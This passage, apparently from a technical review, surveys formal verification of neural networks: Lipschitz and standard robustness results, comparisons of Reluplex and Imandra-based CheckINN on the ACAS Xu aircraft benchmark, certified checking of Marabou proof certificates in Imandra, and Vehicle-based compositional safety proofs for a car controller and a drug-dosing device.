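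Lipschitz robustness is the hardest of these properties to establish when inputs are real-valued. Casadio and colleagues trained eight small networks on pictures of clothing and traffic signs, and checked three of the properties with Marabou on 200 test images. None of the networks satisfied Lipschitz robustness for any image, including the two trained specifically for it. Those two did satisfy standard robustness, with δ = 10, for 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, compared with 0.5% and 0% for networks with ordinary training.

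Later work has continued to check standard robustness, which is weaker than Lipschitz robustness. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) uses Vehicle and Marabou to check networks that steer a drone. Its robustness property has a Lipschitz constant as a parameter but is in effect standard robustness, checked around each training point. Any counterexample also violates Lipschitz robustness, but a network can pass the check without being Lipschitz robust.

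## How the prover compares with dedicated solvers, and how the two came to be combined

### The aircraft benchmark

In the robustness tests, the ball around a face may have contained only 82 images, but the inputs of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, vary continuously, so nobody can test them all. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit in certified aircraft hardware. They then found that 45 small networks could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their solver of the same name on ten safety properties they wrote for these networks.

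Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It recommends the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

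Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. For all 45 networks, it requires that

if distance ≥ 55,947.691 feet, own speed ≥ 1,145 feet per second and intruder speed ≤ 60 feet per second, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.

Under the same conditions, property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score. Properties 3 and 4 cover cases where the intruder is directly ahead, and require that "clear of conflict" does not have the best score. The other six properties each concern one network and one kind of encounter.

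General-purpose solvers do badly on these networks. Katz and colleagues tested four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear problems, on eight simpler queries about two of the networks, with a limit of 4 hours per query. Two of the SMT solvers solved none, the other two solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

### Pruned networks against full ones

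Imandra is a general-purpose tool too, and Desmartin and colleagues concede that it failed on the full networks with every matrix representation they tried. Their successful tests stored matrices as functions and used networks with 90% of the weights pruned. The table compares their results for real-valued pruned networks with those of Katz and colleagues for the full networks. "Decided" means the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample, and the times are averages over decided cases.

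| Property | CheckINN, pruned: decided | Seconds per case | Reluplex, full: decided | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 44 | 669 | 41 of 45 | 9,622 |
| 2 | 9 of 35 | 333 | 36 of 36 | 2,302 |
| 3 | 39 of 41 | 268 | 42 of 42 | 670 |
| 4 | 36 of 41 | 598 | 42 of 42 | 297 |
| 5 | 1 of 1 | 98 | 1 of 1 | 19,355 |
| 6 | 1 of 1 | 98 | 1 of 1 | 180,288 |
| 7 | 0 of 1 | – | 0 of 1 | – |
| 8 | 0 of 1 | – | 1 of 1 | 40,102 |
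| 9 | 1 of 1 | 109 | 1 of 1 | 99,634 |
| 10 | 1 of 1 | 637 | 1 of 1 | 19,944 |

The Reluplex figures here come from the 2017 paper because Desmartin and colleagues copied some of them incorrectly. For property 3 they repeat the row for property 2, and for property 4 they give 32 networks instead of 42. Their own totals for the first four properties are each one network short of the full set.

The CheckINN paper describes its times as "orders of magnitude" faster than Marabou's, although the times in its table are Reluplex's. The claim holds for properties 5, 6 and 9, with one network each. For property 1, CheckINN took 13,387 seconds in total and Reluplex took 394,517, which makes CheckINN about 14 times faster per decided case. For property 4, CheckINN was twice as slow, even though its networks had a tenth of the weights.

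These averages also leave out the cases that ran out of time. Desmartin and colleagues give the time limit as 5 minutes in their text and 5 hours in the table's caption. Five minutes cannot be right for the real-valued networks, since the single case of property 10 took 637 seconds. If the limit was 5 hours, the 24 undecided cases of property 1 took 432,000 seconds, more than Reluplex needed to decide 41 full networks. Five minutes may have been the limit for a second set of tests, on pruned networks with integer weights, where about half the cases finished and average times were all below 200 seconds.

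Reluplex was also no longer the fastest dedicated solver by 2022. Another, based on interval analysis, was about 200 times faster on average. It settled one property within 4 hours that Reluplex had left unresolved after more than 5 days.

### What the verdicts mean

Solvers answer "SAT" when they find values that satisfy a set of constraints and "UNSAT" when no such values exist. Katz and colleagues looked for inputs that violate a property, so in their results SAT means the property fails and UNSAT means it holds. Desmartin and colleagues use the same labels but don't define them in the body of their paper. They list 105 cases as SAT and 3 as UNSAT for the real-valued networks.

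If SAT has its usual meaning, that a counterexample exists, Imandra found 105 counterexamples and proved only three cases, two for property 2 and one for property 10. If SAT means that the theorem holds, Imandra proved 105 cases and refuted three. The second reading fits the paper's text better, because CheckINN reports verifying the real-valued pruned networks and describes an automatic proof of property 1 for a network with integer weights. But SAT would then have opposite meanings in neighbouring columns.

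Pruning changed some results under either reading. Under the usual convention, property 1 fails for 20 pruned networks but holds for at least 41 of the 45 full ones. Under the other reading, property 2 holds for seven pruned networks but only one full network. Property 10 got opposite results on the integer and real-valued versions of the same pruned network.

The small network shows how this can happen. Removing its four smallest weights, those of size 1, leaves

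h1 = ReLU(2·x1)
h2 = ReLU(0)
y = 2·h2

so y is always 0. The pruned network satisfies y ≤ 0 for every input, but the original outputs 1 for the input (0, 1). A proof about a pruned network is useful if that network is the one that goes into the aircraft, and then somebody also has to show that it still gives good advice.

Desmartin and colleagues saw two ways forward, either writing Imandra tactics specifically for neural networks or connecting Imandra to a solver such as Marabou. Their later work took the second approach.

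### Why the work was divided

In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) explains why the two are combined. Languages rich enough to describe a whole system tend to be poor at proving reachability properties of functions on real vectors. Dedicated solvers prove these well, but their input languages are too narrow to describe the system. She compares this combination with F* and Liquid Haskell, two programming languages that already pass routine proofs to SMT solvers.

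She splits a proof about a program containing a network into three lemmas. Let f be the network, e the code that prepares its inputs, u the code that interprets its outputs, and s the rest of the program. Writing u∘f∘e for the three run in sequence, the lemmas are:

1. Ξ(f): the network has property Ξ.
2. For every g, if Ξ(g), then Φ(u∘g∘e).
3. For every h, if Φ(h), then Ψ(s(h)).

Together, these lemmas prove Ψ for the whole program. A dedicated solver proves the first lemma, and a theorem prover suits the third. The second is needed because a network may take numbers scaled to between −1 and 1, while the safety requirement is in metres or feet. The lemmas about g and h hold for any function with the stated property, so if the network is retrained, only the first lemma needs a new proof.

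Under this division, the theorem prover has to accept the solver's answer to the first lemma without checking it, but solvers are large programs with bugs and rounding errors, which attackers can exploit. Komendantskaya considers verifying a mature solver directly close to infeasible. Instead, the solver can produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check.

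### Checking Marabou's answers in Imandra

Anyone can confirm a solver's counterexample by running the network on it, but an UNSAT answer can't be checked this way. Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct answers, and they named externally checkable proofs as a goal. Omri Isac and colleagues later added certificates to Marabou, but their C++ checker also used rounded arithmetic, and nobody had proved it correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues then wrote a new checker that uses exact arithmetic, and proved in Imandra that it never accepts a wrong UNSAT answer (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025).

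Their example is the small network, with the question whether y can lie between 4 and 5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Marabou writes z1 and z2 for the inputs to the two ReLUs and turns the network into linear equations, among them

2·h2 − h1 − y = 0

It also works out bounds for every variable, such as h1 ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 1. It then splits on whether the second ReLU is inactive (z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0) or active (z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2).

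The certificate is a tree with this split at the top and a leaf for each case. Each leaf contains a contradiction vector, which is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. In the inactive leaf, the multiplier is 1 for the equation above and 0 for the other four. The checker adds the relevant bounds, each written as a quantity that cannot be negative. Here these are −h2 (used twice), h1 and y − 4:

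(2·h2 − h1 − y) + 2·(−h2) + h1 + (y − 4) = −4

For any solution, the first bracket would be 0 and the other terms at least 0, so the sum could not be negative. But the variables cancel and leave −4, so there is no solution. In the active leaf, h2 can be as large as 1, and 1 − h2 replaces −h2. The same vector then gives −2, which is also a contradiction.

This question can be answered without a split, because the bound h2 ≤ 1 holds from the start and already limits y to 2. Deciding whether y can reach 1.5 does require a split. The inactive case is as easy as before, but in the active case a contradiction vector has to combine all five equations to derive y ≤ 1, the bound found by hand.

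Finding the right multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. The checker relies only on the converse, that the constraints have no solution if the multipliers give a negative result. The Imandra proof of the converse is nearly 200 lines long, including auxiliary lemmas.

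The checker goes through the tree from the top. At each split on a ReLU, it confirms that the ReLU belongs to the original question, then updates the bounds for the two branches and checks each one. The soundness theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree, no values satisfy the original constraints. The theorem covers trees and networks of every size, so its proof uses induction. The base case is a single leaf, which follows from the result about multipliers. For a split, the proof shows that every solution of the constraints before the split also solves those of one of the branches. Imandra derived the form of the induction automatically, and the users supplied lemmas and specified where to apply them. General inductive reasoning is hard to apply to trained networks, but it works well here because people wrote the checker and understand its structure.

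Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on questions about two kinds of network, a vehicle collision predictor with 137 ReLUs and robot controllers with 32. Marabou produced 506 certificates. The team ran the checker on the 456 smaller than 5 megabytes, and it accepted all of them.

| Average time in seconds | Collision predictor | Robot controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Solving in Marabou | 5.40 | 5.62 |
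| Checking in C++ | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Checking in Imandra | 24.64 | 26.72 |

Checking in Imandra took almost five times as long as solving, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to exact arithmetic and the use of lists, and they suggest maps as a faster alternative. CheckINN involved the same trade-off, since lists made induction easier but computation slower. They also suggest that checking time may grow in proportion to solving time, regardless of network size, but the two benchmarks had nearly equal solving times, so they cannot establish this.

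Both networks are smaller than those of ACAS Xu. The tests also ran without an important Marabou optimisation that uses facts about ReLU to tighten variable bounds during the search. The Imandra checker includes code for these steps, but its developers have not proved that code sound, and they consider the steps key to solving larger problems. The soundness theorem also doesn't cover the translation of a network file and a property into equations and bounds, so if Marabou translates the wrong network, the checker can correctly accept a certificate for the wrong question.

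### Proving that a car stays on the road

A certificate concerns a network on its own. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use Imandra to reason about the system around it. They write the system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S the ordinary software and W a model of the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole, they look for a property ψ of the network such that

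ψ(N) and, for every f, if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f)))

The user writes ψ in Vehicle, the specification language the drone study used. Vehicle can train a network towards ψ. It sends ψ(N) to Marabou, then exports ψ to a theorem prover, where the user proves the second half. In 2025 Vehicle could export only to Agda. The 2026 version adds Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

In their main example, a network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and a sensor reports the car's distance from the centre of the road with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading a and the previous reading b, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The property ψ requires that if both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then

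−1.25 < N(a, b) + 2·a − b < 1.25

So the network may differ from the formula b − 2·a by less than 1.25. Call the difference d. At each step, the car's position changes by its velocity plus the wind. Substituting N(a, b) = b − 2·a + d into these equations cancels the old position and velocity, and leaves

next position = change in wind + previous sensor error − 2 · current sensor error + d

The absolute value of the right-hand side is less than 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3. The next reading therefore lies between −3.25 and 3.25, and ψ applies again at the next step. If the car starts at rest in the middle of the road with no wind, it stays within 3 units of the centre forever. Daggitt and colleagues proved this kind of safety by induction in all four provers. Tools that automatically analyse a network together with its surroundings can usually cover only a limited time, rarely more than a few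 hundred steps.

In Imandra, the exported network is an opaque function, so the prover has access to its type but not its definition. The property that Marabou verified becomes an axiom about that function. Statements in Imandra are already functions that return true or false, so exporting to Imandra is simpler than exporting to Agda or Rocq. But Imandra had no library for tensors, the arrays of numbers that Vehicle uses for inputs and outputs. Daggitt and colleagues wrote 1,739 lines of supporting Imandra code, in which a tensor is a record containing a list of dimensions and a list of values.

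In the Agda and Rocq exports, the prover can check through Vehicle that the network file is still the one Marabou verified. The Imandra export has no such check, so a user could replace the file and keep the old axiom. The Isabelle/HOL export lacks the check too, but there Vehicle states the property as an assumption of a named context, not as an axiom for the whole theory.

Imandra's standard libraries have no exponentials, logarithms, limits or derivatives, so it can't yet handle more complicated physics. Daggitt and colleagues used Rocq for their second example, a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. They had to prove that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe level, which involves finding the peak of a curve built from exponentials. The proof takes about 1,200 lines and relies on Rocq's large mathematical libraries. The researchers expect the Imandra community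 to build comparable libraries over time.

Daggitt and colleagues also explain why they no longer write the network in the prover, as CheckINN did. Trained networks can have millions of weights, and they cite CheckINN among the earlier attempts that had trouble scaling. No prover they know of can train a network or put it on custom hardware, and tools built inside one prover would be of no use in the others. They accept that users must now trust Vehicle's translation, and that the prover can no longer reason about a network's internal structure, which rules out proofs such as the one planned for the happy faces. They know of no practical system whose safety proof needs such reasoning.

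Imandra's proof about the car does not yet use the certificate checker. The axiom about the network relies on Marabou's result and Vehicle's report of it. Daggitt and colleagues plan to import Marabou's proofs into Imandra, together with executable versions of the networks, so that the checker can verify the claims that Imandra now accepts as axioms.
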